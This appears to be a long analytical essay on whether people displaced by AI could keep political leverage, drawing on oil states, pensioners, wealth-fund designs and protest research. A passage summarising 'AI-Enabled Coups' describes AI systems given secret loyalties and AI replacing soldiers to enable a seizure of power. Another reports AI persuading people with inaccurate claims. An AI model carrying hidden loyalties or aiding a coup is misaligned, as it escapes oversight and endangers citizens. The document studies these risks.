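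Some weaker democracies have also coped with oil wealth. Guyana's democracy was fragile when the country found a huge oil field in 2015, but Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* concludes that oil has not transformed its politics as the theory predicts. Timor-Leste is poor and one of the most oil-dependent countries in the world, yet it has built a stable democracy since independence in 2002. Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades from 1958 while living largely on oil, but then lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro.

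Even so, *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by the political scientist Thad Dunning showing that Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Dunning argues that this is because oil can pay for public services, which makes the rich less afraid that voters will tax them. If the rich owned the AI, they would not have the same reassurance, because voters would want to tax the income from it.

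Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil didn't harm. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, and already had little corruption, sound courts and an attentive press. It invested the oil proceeds in a fund that was worth more than $300,000 per person by early 2025.

But Norway's government has always depended on its citizens. It gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and most adults work and pay tax. The governments of Britain, Canada and the United States, the other rich democracies that Wiens and colleagues mention, also depend on their citizens. The finding that democracies survive oil wealth therefore comes largely from countries whose governments still needed their people, so it is less reassuring about a world where governments don't.

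### Gulf citizens and the workers they depend on

Saudi citizens have free public health care and schooling and pay no income tax on their wages. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines in the world. *Position*, a paper proposing a tax on AI use, is wrong to claim that most citizens of these two countries "live in abject poverty" (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026). It makes the same claim about Venezuela, where poverty did become widespread after the economy collapsed in the 2010s.

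The main thing Gulf citizens lack is political power. The Saudi king appoints the members of the national consultative assembly. Omanis elect one chamber of their assembly, but the sultan chooses the government and can make law by decree. Kuwait had the most powerful parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The position of Gulf citizens is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

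Oil doesn't guarantee comfort either. Between 1995 and 2014, Equatorial Guinea received about as much resource income per person as Oman, slightly over $8,000 a year, and each country's autocrat had been in power since the 1970s. Yet most people in Equatorial Guinea remained very poor, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand births in 2010, down from 263 in 1971.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine draw on, think rulers of oil states share the oil money when they fear a revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar. He needed the rebels to stop fighting, even though he had little need of their taxes. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending. In neighbouring Bahrain, the government crushed the protests with the help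 of Saudi troops.

These cases fit the view that people gain concessions by being dangerous to a ruler, whether or not the ruler needs their work. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and armed drones to end the protection this gives them.

Foreigners do much of the Gulf's work. They make up nearly nine tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and neither economy could run without them. Yet a migrant's right to stay usually depends on having an employer, very few migrants can become citizens, and the Emirates have deported workers for striking. Employers can also recruit replacements from much larger and poorer countries. Qatar loosened employers' control over migrants and introduced a minimum wage before hosting the 2022 football World Cup, but largely because of pressure from abroad.

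The Gulf states therefore provide for their citizens but rely on migrant workers for labor, and they have given neither group political power. Like slaves and serfs, migrant workers find it very hard to use their leverage together, in their case because the government can deport them.

Saudi Arabia has recently begun to need more of its own citizens' work, as it tries to reduce its reliance on oil. It has encouraged women to take jobs and has let them drive since 2018. *The Intelligence Curse* connects these reforms to this economic change. But a few weeks before the driving ban ended, the government arrested several of the women who had campaigned against it. The need for their work seems to have brought Saudi women more personal freedom but not much more influence over the government.

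### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has both oil income and elections. The state puts part of its oil royalties into a permanent fund, from which it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, starting at $1,000. It abolished its personal income tax in 1980, which left the state government heavily dependent on oil.

Oil prices collapsed after 2014, and Alaska ran a large deficit. Under the formula in state law, each resident should have received a dividend of about $2,050 in 2016, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed half the money and they received $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017. The state constitution protects the Permanent Fund's capital, but legislators have to approve the dividend every year and the governor can reduce it.

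Since then, legislators have set the amount themselves instead of following the formula. The dividend reached a record $3,284 in 2022, a year of high oil prices, and was back to $1,000 in 2025, when a dollar bought less than a third of what it had in 1982.

Unlike Saudis, Alaskans could respond by voting. In 2018, they elected Mike Dunleavy as governor after he promised to pay the full dividend. He then proposed deep cuts to the state university and other services, and the backlash led to a campaign to remove him from office. The dividend shrank partly because voters also wanted public services and didn't want an income tax, so the government was still responding to its citizens. But even where everyone can vote, a payment can be insecure if politicians have to approve it every year, and plans to share AI income would face the same difficulty.

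### How far the comparison with AI holds

Every oil state has depended on human labour. Iran's shah had a lavishly funded army in 1978, but strikes by oil workers nearly stopped the country's exports and helped to bring him down. Oil states also need officials, police and soldiers, although they can hire some of them from abroad, as Bahrain has done with its police. They buy food, machinery and expertise from countries where people still do the work. A Gulf ruler therefore depends much less on his own citizens than on human labour in general.

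AI could remove dependence on both, so even a small group of essential workers would have nothing to withhold. Oil also runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop the skills of people they will need to tax again. As Drago and Laine point out, AI gives them no such reason. In these respects, AI could be worse than oil for ordinary people's political power.

Much of the world's oil wealth went to governments that were already authoritarian, while many of the countries now adopting AI have long-established elections, courts and opposition parties. The history of oil states suggests that this difference matters a great deal. There is little evidence from them that a new source of income would by itself bring down an established democracy, but they can't show whether a democracy would survive if machines also replaced its officials and soldiers.

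The evidence is most worrying for people who already live under authoritarian governments. Oil has helped such governments resist pressure for democracy even though they still needed people to work and fight for them. If AI gave these governments a large income and also reduced that need, their citizens would probably have less chance of gaining political power than they have now.

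## Whether votes, law and shared ownership can protect people who are not needed

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can have political power without being needed for their work. They cannot strike, yet older people vote at higher rates than any other age group and politicians are wary of cutting their benefits. In the 2024 US presidential election, 74.7 percent of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with 47.7 percent of those aged 18 to 24, according to USAFacts' *How does voter turnout in the US differ by state, age, sex*. These figures come from a survey, and people sometimes misreport whether they voted (U.S. Census Bureau, *2024 Presidential Election Voting and Registration Tables Now Available*, 2025), but Pew Research Center found the same age pattern among voters whose turnout it had validated.

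If pensioners can defend themselves this well, perhaps everyone could do so after automation. That depends on where pensioners' power comes from.

### How pensioners became powerful

Older Americans were once the least politically active age group, but by the early 1980s they were voting, donating and contacting officials more than younger people. Andrea Louise Campbell's *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* attributes much of this change to Social Security, the federal pension programme created in 1935. By the 1970s it covered nearly all older people and kept almost all recipients out of poverty. Retired people had time for politics and an obvious stake in what the government did. Parties and lobby groups also had a reason to seek them out, because the shared pension had made them a constituency with a common interest.

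President Ronald Reagan's government proposed in 1981 to pay smaller pensions to people who retired early and to postpone cost-of-living increases. Older people sent Congress a surge of letters, and the proposals soon failed. Two decades later, they fought George W. Bush's plan to privatise part of Social Security, and that plan also failed. But they lost in 1983, when Congress delayed a cost-of-living increase by six months, began taxing some benefits and raised the retirement age for younger workers.

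Richer Americans are usually more active in politics than poorer ones, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found the reverse when Social Security was at issue. In 1992, the poorest two fifths of older people got more than 80 percent of their income from the programme, while the richest fifth got 18 percent. The poorer they were, the more likely they were to complain to an official about it. This finding comes from a survey of only 235 older people, and the estimated chance of complaining was no higher than 6 percent at any income. Still, the finding suggests that living on a government payment need not make people politically passive.

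### Which of their advantages would carry over

A majority without work would share some of these advantages. They would have plenty of free time, a common interest in keeping their income, and enough votes to win elections without allies. Their political engagement would also depend on how the government designed their payments. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* reports that programmes for everyone generally create engaged voters, while only some programmes for the poor do. It also finds that old-age payments in the 1930s cost President Franklin Roosevelt votes in Republican-leaning counties, because they made elderly Republicans more likely to vote.

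Other advantages that pensioners have would not last for people replaced by AI. Pensioners can say that they paid into the system, which spares them the stigma of welfare. Roosevelt said that these contributions gave them a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions. He was wrong about the legal right, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to future benefits and that Congress can change them. The moral claim has still been very effective. The first generation to lose its work to AI could make a similar claim, but its grandchildren might never have had a job to base one on.

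Pensioners also have working relatives. If a government cuts pensions, some nurses and truck drivers will have to support their parents, so the cut also angers people whose work the country needs. If the nurses and drivers had lost their jobs, the cut would not hurt anyone with leverage.

Workers also have a selfish reason to support pensions, because they expect to grow old. Halfway through automation, people who still had jobs might similarly support a basic income in case they lost them. But someone who owned a large part of the AI industry would have little reason to expect to need one. Support could therefore be strongest at that halfway stage and weaken later, as fewer taxpayers could imagine needing a basic income.

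Some of pensioners' apparent power comes from older people who still work. *Gerontocracy is everywhere* reports that the number of American workers over 65 has risen by a third in a decade and that older people hold many senior posts in companies and universities. A jobless majority would have no such allies in senior posts.

The pensioner example is therefore much weaker evidence about a society where hardly anyone has work to withdraw.

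### Krier's objection

People discussing AI online use the phrase "permanent underclass" for those who reach full automation without owning capital and then cannot catch up. The AI policy researcher Séb Krier objected in June 2026 that this idea treats ownership of capital as the only thing that matters and ignores law and democracy. People without shares in AI companies could still vote to tax the shareholders.

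In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who correctly saw that industrialisation was pushing down wages and concentrating wealth, but did not foresee that democracies would respond with welfare states. They argue that voters don't want to starve, and that if AI displaced most workers, most of the electorate would demand redistribution, rather than just a poor minority.

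They also draw on selectorate theory, which resembles Lizzeri and Persico's argument that politicians who need many votes have to offer things that benefit everyone. A dictator with $1 billion to spend can give $1 million each to a thousand generals and officials. An elected leader who needs 50 million votes could give each voter only $20, and does better to spend the money on schools. The theory applies whether or not the voters have jobs, as long as the leader needs their votes.

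The incentive to redistribute would be very strong. In a country of 100 people where one owner receives 9,010 a year and everyone else receives 10, a 10 percent income tax, shared equally among all 100, would raise each of the other 99 from 10 to 19. The owner would lose 891, which is the total the others would gain.

The owner would therefore be willing to spend up to 891 a year to prevent the tax. Bribing 50 voters to form a majority with him would cost at least 450, and a secret ballot would make it hard to check how they voted. Funding a few politicians' campaigns could cost far less. The inequality that gives voters a reason to tax the owner therefore also gives him a reason to weaken their votes.

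### What makes a government obey its own laws

Borretti gives the best reply to Krier in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*. Countries with secure property rights tend to do better than countries that seize people's wealth, because people work and invest less when they expect the state to take their wealth. But if AI did all the work, a government could seize a company without reducing its output. Borretti aims this argument at shareholders who think their wealth will protect them. It applies equally to everyone else's rights, since a government that could break the law without losing any output would have one less reason to obey it.

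*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* adds, much as Duvenaud does, that democracies redistribute partly because national power has depended on a productive workforce. Machines that replace workers could remove that reason too.

Borretti's argument supports half of Krier's objection. If shares are worth something only while the state enforces shareholders' rights, then who controls the state matters more than who owns capital. Election results and court rulings take effect only if officials, police and soldiers act on them. If machines did those jobs, whether the results and rulings took effect would depend on who gave the machines their orders.

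Law makes it easier for people to act together, which leverage alone does not. When a government cancels an election, for example, everyone learns at the same moment that it has broken the rules. But this deters a government only if people can do something about it.

Goldstein and Salib think votes, law and shared ownership could still protect people who are not needed. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state funded by AI taxes would stop caring about its citizens, as some oil states have. Goldstein and Salib answer that such a state would depend on the AI's owners for revenue. If ownership were widespread, citizens could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to shut down production, much as workers can strike today.

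This seems to conflict with their argument that if one private company owned all the AI in a democracy, voters could easily have the government expropriate it and share out the proceeds. That is reassuring if the government answers to voters. But a government that can easily take AI from a company can probably also take it from millions of small owners, whose threat to shut down production would then be worth very little.

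Goldstein and Salib also consider a state whose AI enforcers make revolt impossible. They suggest that AI agents with little wealth and goals of their own might want redistribution too, which would force leaders to bargain. This is possible, but it would be strange for people to rely on it, because AI systems independent enough to bargain with a government might bargain only for themselves.

### How inequality weakens democracy while people still vote

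People can lose influence without any government breaking the law. In *AI's Economic Peril*, Bell and Korinek (2023) describe a cycle in which AI widens the gap between rich and poor, inequality weakens democracy, and a weaker democracy does less to reduce inequality. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) list several ways inequality damages democracy, including elite influence, corruption, populism and public discontent. They think a sudden shock, such as AI displacing many workers at once, could speed up the cycle.

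This danger could begin while nearly everyone still has a job, and could leave people with less influence when they most need it to secure an income without work.

Daron Acemoglu's book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, published in August 2026, argues that something similar has already begun. In an episode of the podcast Pitchfork Economics of the same name, he said that democracy did well in the industrial age partly because companies needed more workers as they grew. Elections and trade unions kept employers from coercing these workers, so employers had to pay them more. Digital technology weakened the connection between growth and the need for workers by letting companies expand without hiring.

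American middle-class incomes grew by 2.5 percent a year for about three decades after the Second World War, but by only about 0.5 percent a year in recent decades, according to *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes, 2026). Over 30 years, a family's income more than doubles at the first rate and rises by about 16 percent at the second. Acemoglu thinks people withdraw their support from a democracy that does so little for them. He doubts that democracy can survive if AI automates more and more work and concentrates wealth among very few people.

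He dates the backlash against liberal democracy mainly to the 2010s, although American inequality rose sharply in the 1980s. He attributes the delay partly to culture, arguing that educated liberals tried to impose their values on communities that did not share them, and that radio hosts and politicians exploited the resentment. He also points out that Sweden had many billionaires in the 2000s who did no noticeable harm to its politics, because its institutions made it hard to turn money into power. Inequality therefore seems dangerous mainly where the rich can buy influence. But the Swedish example can't show whether the same institutions would withstand a far larger concentration of wealth.

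### Whose opinions become policy

Political scientists have tried to measure how much influence ordinary Americans have now. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes, asked between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among Americans with middle incomes and among those at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded where major interest groups stood and whether the government made the change within four years.

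Gilens and Page found that middle-income opinion had almost no estimated effect on policy once they accounted for the affluent and interest groups, although it seemed to matter a good deal when considered alone. Its coefficient was 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when only a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when four fifths did.

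Other researchers think these results make the middle class look weaker than it is. The opinions of middle-income and rich people are strongly correlated (0.78 in the data), so it is hard to tell which group the government follows. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the method could greatly underestimate the middle class's influence. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent.

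The critics are right that these data don't show the rich governing against everyone else's wishes. Gilens and Page accept that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but attribute this to the affluent wanting the same policies, so they and their critics disagree more about the cause than the outcome.

The irrelevance argument depends on why ordinary people get the policies they want. A nurse and a surgeon both depend on wages and both suffer in a recession, so it is not surprising that they agree about many policies. After full automation, the main political question might be how much to tax the owners of AI, and owners and non-owners would have opposite interests on that question. If ordinary people get their way today because the affluent agree with them, they could lose a great deal when that agreement ends.

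The study's affluent group also consists largely of well-paid professionals rather than billionaires. Many of them would lose their work too, and could then use their money and political experience to support the majority, at least until the money ran out.

### Replacing wages with payments or property

Companies and researchers have proposed ways to give people an income without work. According to *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund and a tax on robots, while Anthropic has raised the possibility of public wealth funds and taxes on computing. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) compare such plans by how much control they give people over the machines that produce the income.

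Under a basic income, the government sends everyone cash. People can influence the amount only by voting, and legislators can cut it in any budget. Recipients can buy shares with whatever they save, but they may choose not to, or the payment may be too small to leave any savings.

The tax on AI use that Irwin and colleagues propose is a way to fund a basic income rather than an alternative to one. Payments would then depend on AI companies as well as legislators. Companies may hide some sales or threaten to move abroad, and governments competing for data centres may lower the tax. Taxing AI where customers use it would make moving abroad less useful, but the tax would still not give people who receive the income any power over the AI companies.

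A public investment fund owns shares on everyone's behalf. Trammell and Ho point out that the fund receives dividends wherever a company operates, and that the government can vote as a shareholder as well as pass laws. This gives the state more influence over AI companies, but citizens benefit only if they control the state. Politicians can easily reduce the dividend paid to citizens, as Alaska's legislators have done even though the constitution protects the fund itself.

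If people own shares individually, they receive dividends without the government handling the money and can vote at shareholder meetings. To take that income away, a government would have to seize property from millions of people rather than cut a budget. But the shares protect people only while courts enforce ownership. A small shareholder also has little influence alone, and organising millions of them would be difficult.

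Equal ownership may not stay equal either. Many people would sell their shares if the law allowed it. Trammell also notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, when discussing the economist Thomas Piketty, that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones because the rich save more of their income and earn better returns. Suppose ordinary citizens start with half of all capital, earn 5 percent a year and spend four fifths of that income, so their holdings grow by 1 percent a year. If the rich earn 7 percent and spend a seventh of it, their holdings grow by 6 percent. The citizens' share falls to 19 percent after 30 years and about 8 percent after 50.

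Trammell and Ho also describe a more extreme version, in which each citizen owns a piece of valuable equipment and can physically shut it down. They admit that a "kill switch" may sound cartoonish and that doing it badly would be very dangerous. For example, a hacker might trigger thousands of switches, or a small group might turn off a city's water. They use the idea to show what it would take to give people without jobs something like the power to strike.

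Korinek and Suh's model illustrates how much power this could give citizens. In the earlier example, with ten units of capital per worker and full automation, stopping all human work would reduce output from 11 to 10, or about 9 percent. If citizens instead switched off four of the ten units of capital, output would fall from 11 to 7, or about 36 percent.

| Source of income | Who controls the payment | Who could stop it | What recipients could withhold |
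|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | The government | Legislators, or a ruler who ignores them | Their votes |
| Tax on AI use | The government, though companies must pay it first | Legislators, or companies that avoid the tax | Their votes |
| Public investment fund | The government and the managers it appoints | A government that cuts the dividend or spends the fund | Their votes |
| Individual shares | Company boards, which shareholders elect | Boards that pay no dividend, or a state that seizes the shares | Votes in elections and at shareholder meetings |
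| Individual machines with a physical switch | The owner | Anyone who can seize the machine or disable the switch | The machine's output |

Only the last arrangement gives people leverage that doesn't depend on someone else respecting a vote. It would work only if the government could not replace the machines quickly and people could coordinate their use of the switches. Individual shares come somewhat closer to leverage than a basic income does, because a government is more visible when it seizes shares than when it cuts a payment.

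Trammell and Ho think worries about basic income may be too fatalistic. Rich countries already support many people whose work employers don't value highly, including disabled people and especially the elderly. One reason is that when one rich person cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes fund the courts that make him pay. Such a system could support people without work indefinitely, but it could also break down if the rich agreed among themselves to stop paying. Trammell and Ho compare relying on this system to relying on wealthy owners to give to charity because their friends expect it, which they say nobody proposes.

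### Autor on contribution

The labour economist David Autor argues that democracy needs citizens who contribute to society as well as make claims on it. This concern is separate from whether people have leverage. Even if nobody could cut off a basic income, people who lived on it might lose the standing to ask for more, and taxpayers might come to resent them.

Social Security offers some support for this view. Campbell thinks people feel free to fight for their pensions partly because they believe they have paid for them. But most of today's pension spending comes from today's workers, so this belief matters more than how the programme is financed. A government might create a similar belief without paid work, for example by treating a basic income as people's share of AI that companies trained on their writing. Acemoglu proposes giving people property rights over their data, which would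 mean actually paying them for something they supply.

Tying political standing to contribution can justify excluding people. Property qualifications and taxpayer-only voting rested on the same idea. Children, carers and severely disabled people have a claim on society whether or not they are paid. Bell and Korinek warn against making people work to qualify for benefits if jobs become scarce, since this would punish them for failing to find work that doesn't exist.

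If Autor is mainly concerned about respect, volunteering and caring for others could provide it. To keep their leverage too, people would need work that others depend on. Acemoglu therefore wants companies to build AI that helps electricians and nurses do harder tasks, rather than AI that replaces these workers, and governments to stop taxing labour more heavily than machines. While this worked, it would protect people better than any payment, but competition would push companies to replace workers whenever that was cheaper.

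### Protections adopted in advance

People who still have leverage could use it to win protections for when they lose it. Promises of money are the least reliable because whoever makes them can break them once people have lost that leverage, which is known as the commitment problem. The vote is harder to take back, but a government could let everyone keep voting and still stop responding to voters.

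Some protections gain political support after they begin. Social Security paid small pensions to a minority of retired people in its early years, and it created the constituency that later defended it. A small dividend from AI today might likewise gain millions of defenders before machines took over most work. Those defenders could protect it only if elections still decided who governs.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* doubts that AI companies can design such protections in advance. It points out that Roosevelt's New Deal came while sit-down strikes and radical rivals were pressuring him. Nobody is yet putting comparable pressure on AI companies or the government. In an April 2026 poll that asked Americans to name the country's most important issue, at most 1 percent could have named AI. The paper predicts a serious backlash only if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points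 and people blame AI, though it calls this threshold a guess.

People have the most leverage now, when they have the least reason to use it. If they wait for a crisis, they might still have some leverage, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages collapse before the economy stops needing people. But in the model's fastest scenario, workers would have only about two years between the two events to win protections that had to last indefinitely.

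## Whether displaced people could still organise and resist

People without jobs cannot strike, but they can still march, block roads, refuse to obey and, as a last resort, revolt. Whether that would force a government to listen depends on whether AI makes it easier to suppress or divide them.

### Why each person waits for the others

Every protest faces a collective-action problem, which the economist Mancur Olson made famous in 1965. If a protest succeeds, everyone benefits, including the people who stayed at home. But those who join risk arrest or injury, and the risk is greatest when few others turn up.

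Suppose a reform would be worth $50,000 to each citizen, and one more protester raises its chance of success by one in 100,000. The reform then gives each person a reason to protest worth only 50 cents. Most people who protest also have other reasons, such as anger, duty or loyalty to friends, which might be worth $100 to them. If the police can arrest 500 people in a day, and an arrest costs someone $10,000, a person will join a crowd of $n$ people when

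$$100.50 > 10{,}000 \times \frac{500}{n}.$$

A protest that requires a crowd of about 50,000 will draw one if people expect a crowd that large, but nobody will come if they expect a small one. A government can therefore prevent a protest, even one that most people would like to join, by keeping them from finding out how many others would come.

People without work have more free time, as Duvenaud points out, and no employer who could fire them for protesting. But if they live on state payments, the government could stop paying those who protest.

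Surveillance may matter more than either. Crowds protect people because the police can't arrest everyone at once, but police who can identify faces on camera can arrest people later. If they could impose a penalty equivalent to $10,000 on 5 percent of any crowd, joining would cost each person $500 on average, and no crowd would be large enough to make it worthwhile.

### Why protest has worked

Peaceful protest has a better record than armed revolt. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) studied major campaigns worldwide between 1900 and 2006 and found that 53 percent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) extended the count to 2019 for campaigns that tried to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory. Among the 565 that had ended, 51 percent of the nonviolent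 campaigns and 26 percent of the violent ones had achieved their aim within a year of their peak.

More people are willing to join a march than an armed rebellion, so nonviolent campaigns tend to be larger and more diverse. Violence against them is also more likely to backfire. A government can describe armed rebels as terrorists, but when it shoots unarmed people, it may lose support at home and abroad and bring more people onto the streets. Officials and soldiers can also change sides more safely when the other side isn't trying to kill them.

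These changes of side often decide the outcome. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners came to support the campaign against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions. During Sudan's revolution in 2019, unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government.

Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns succeeded more often than violent ones even after accounting for the type of government, its military strength and how harshly it responded, so their advantage doesn't seem to come from facing weaker governments. A more serious limitation is that the data can't include movements that a government stopped before they grew large, which would be all of them if surveillance worked perfectly.

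Protest has also become less effective. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65 percent in the 1990s but has been below 34 percent since 2010, while only 8 percent of violent campaigns have succeeded since then. Chenoweth mainly blames changes in the movements themselves, including their size. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent in the 2010s. Governments may also have learned to respond better, for example by infiltrating movements and provoking them into violence.

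Chenoweth also thinks recent movements have relied too much on demonstrations and too little on general strikes and mass disobedience, which disrupt a government more. This is discouraging for people without work, who would have to rely on demonstrations even more.

### When machines replace soldiers

In Serbia, South Africa and Sudan, the government lost because people it relied on stopped helping it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone who wanted to seize power has so far needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need.

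"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three main dangers. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which would show only after the army depended on them. A small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Much of this reasoning about coups also applies to an established government facing a protest. Soldiers may refuse to fire because they have relatives in the crowd or fear a trial if the government falls, but neither reason would stop an armed drone.

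However, AI could be built to refuse some orders. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to build systems that refuse to help with coups, and to test them for secret loyalties. A machine that would never fire on unarmed people could protect a crowd better than a frightened young soldier. But soldiers decide separately, so a government can't be sure how many will obey, whereas drones running the same software would probably all obey or all refuse. The outcome would then depend on who could change the software.

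Machines could also make protests much easier to suppress without replacing all police and soldiers. If a government needed 100,000 of them to hold its capital, some would have relatives among the protesters. If machines reduced that number to 5,000, the government could choose the most loyal, pay them extremely well or recruit from abroad, as Bahrain has done.

### Facial recognition in China

The most direct evidence on whether AI can prevent unrest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used a database of news reports to find 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It also searched nearly three million government purchasing contracts and found about 28,000 between facial-recognition companies and the police or other security agencies.

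The study followed each prefecture, an administrative area that usually includes a city and its surroundings, from quarter to quarter. Security agencies bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies), facial recognition purchases rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

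It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced unrest. Agencies buy more facial recognition where they have had unrest, so a simple comparison could make it look as though the technology causes it. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but isn't controlled by the police. They used measures such as thunder, rain and visibility to work out which conditions usually went with unrest, then checked whether those conditions led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

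An increase of one standard deviation in security agencies' past AI purchases weakened the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter, so conditions that would have led to four extra incidents led to about three. When the agencies had also bought cameras, the weather's effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by public bodies outside security, such as hospitals and schools, also made no difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

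The estimate for facial recognition alone is imprecise, and in some versions of the analysis it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests. The rest were demands and threats, and most incidents fell far short of an uprising. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, but their findings suggest that AI was already making local unrest somewhat easier to prevent several years ago, when machines could do very little of people's work.

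Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. The change is small, but it reduces the number of officers who might have to decide whether to obey an order to break up a crowd.

The purchases also helped the industry grow. Two years after winning their first security contract in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about 49 percent more software. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so one government's response to unrest may give other governments better tools.

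### What AI persuasion can and can't do

A government that could talk people out of protesting would have less need to police them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that tested how well AI persuades people. In three of the experiments, an AI system or a human tried to change a participant's view on a British policy question in a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

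The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the questions and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved participants' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Coaching the debaters with the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human. Its advantage seems to have come from making many more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 under those limits. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

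In the remaining experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21 pence.

These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the policy experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. When participants in the charity experiment got another chance to donate after about four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect.

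One conversation is therefore a poor way to control anyone's politics. The participants had also agreed to a paid study, and few people would spend 15 minutes listening to a government they distrusted. But hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and a chatbot could repeat its message indefinitely. The experiments don't show what years of slightly biased answers would do.

Even short-lived persuasion could stop a protest. In the example of the 50,000 protesters, the government only needs people to believe that the crowd will be small, and only until the day of the protest has passed. A government could send messages to this effect to millions of people the night before, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test messages of this kind.

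### Whether losing work divides people or unites them

Paolo Natali argued in The New Republic in 2026 that people displaced by AI will struggle to organise at all. Steelworkers and mill workers built unions around a shared craft, workplace and opponent. Natali thinks AI eliminates jobs before the people who do them come to see themselves as a group. He describes a software engineer who now mostly supervises AI coding agents and seems proud of it.

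The payroll data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied give some support to the idea that displaced people would find it harder to organise, because firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them. When a factory lays off 500 people, they know one another and know whom to blame, but 500 graduates who miss out because dozens of firms each decided not to hire a few of them may never meet.

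Research on industrial robots suggests that people react politically to automation, though not necessarily by turning against the owners of the machines. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in 2018 that Donald Trump did better in the 2016 election in parts of the United States where industry had adopted more robots. They estimated that he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if robot use had not grown in the years before the election.

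Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found in 2021 that people in Western Europe who were more exposed to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties and less confident that they could influence politics. Robots were one of several pressures on industrial areas, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain.

These votes affected who won power, so displaced workers were not politically irrelevant. But radical-right parties campaigned mainly against immigration, which set native workers against foreign ones. The premise that AI can divide people is plausible partly because automation seems to have already helped divide them, without anyone using AI to do so.

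Natali probably gives too much weight to shared occupations, though. One of his examples is the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a group of American unions that formed in the 1930s and recruited everyone in a factory, whatever their craft. The Luddites, another of his examples, did share a craft. Natali credits them with starting the reforms that led to Britain's Factory Acts, but the government first responded by sending in troops and making machine-breaking punishable by death.

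Unemployed people have also organised without a workplace. In Argentina in the late 1990s, protesters known as *piqueteros*, many of whom had lost their jobs, blocked main roads until the government offered them benefits and temporary work. They came from many trades but lived in the same neighbourhoods and wanted the same payments. After police killed two of them at a protest in June 2002, public anger led the president to bring forward the next election.

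The piqueteros had leverage without having jobs, because other people needed the roads they blocked. An automated economy would also need roads, power lines and data centres, so disrupting them could still do serious damage. Whether people could keep a blockade going would depend on how well the government could police it.

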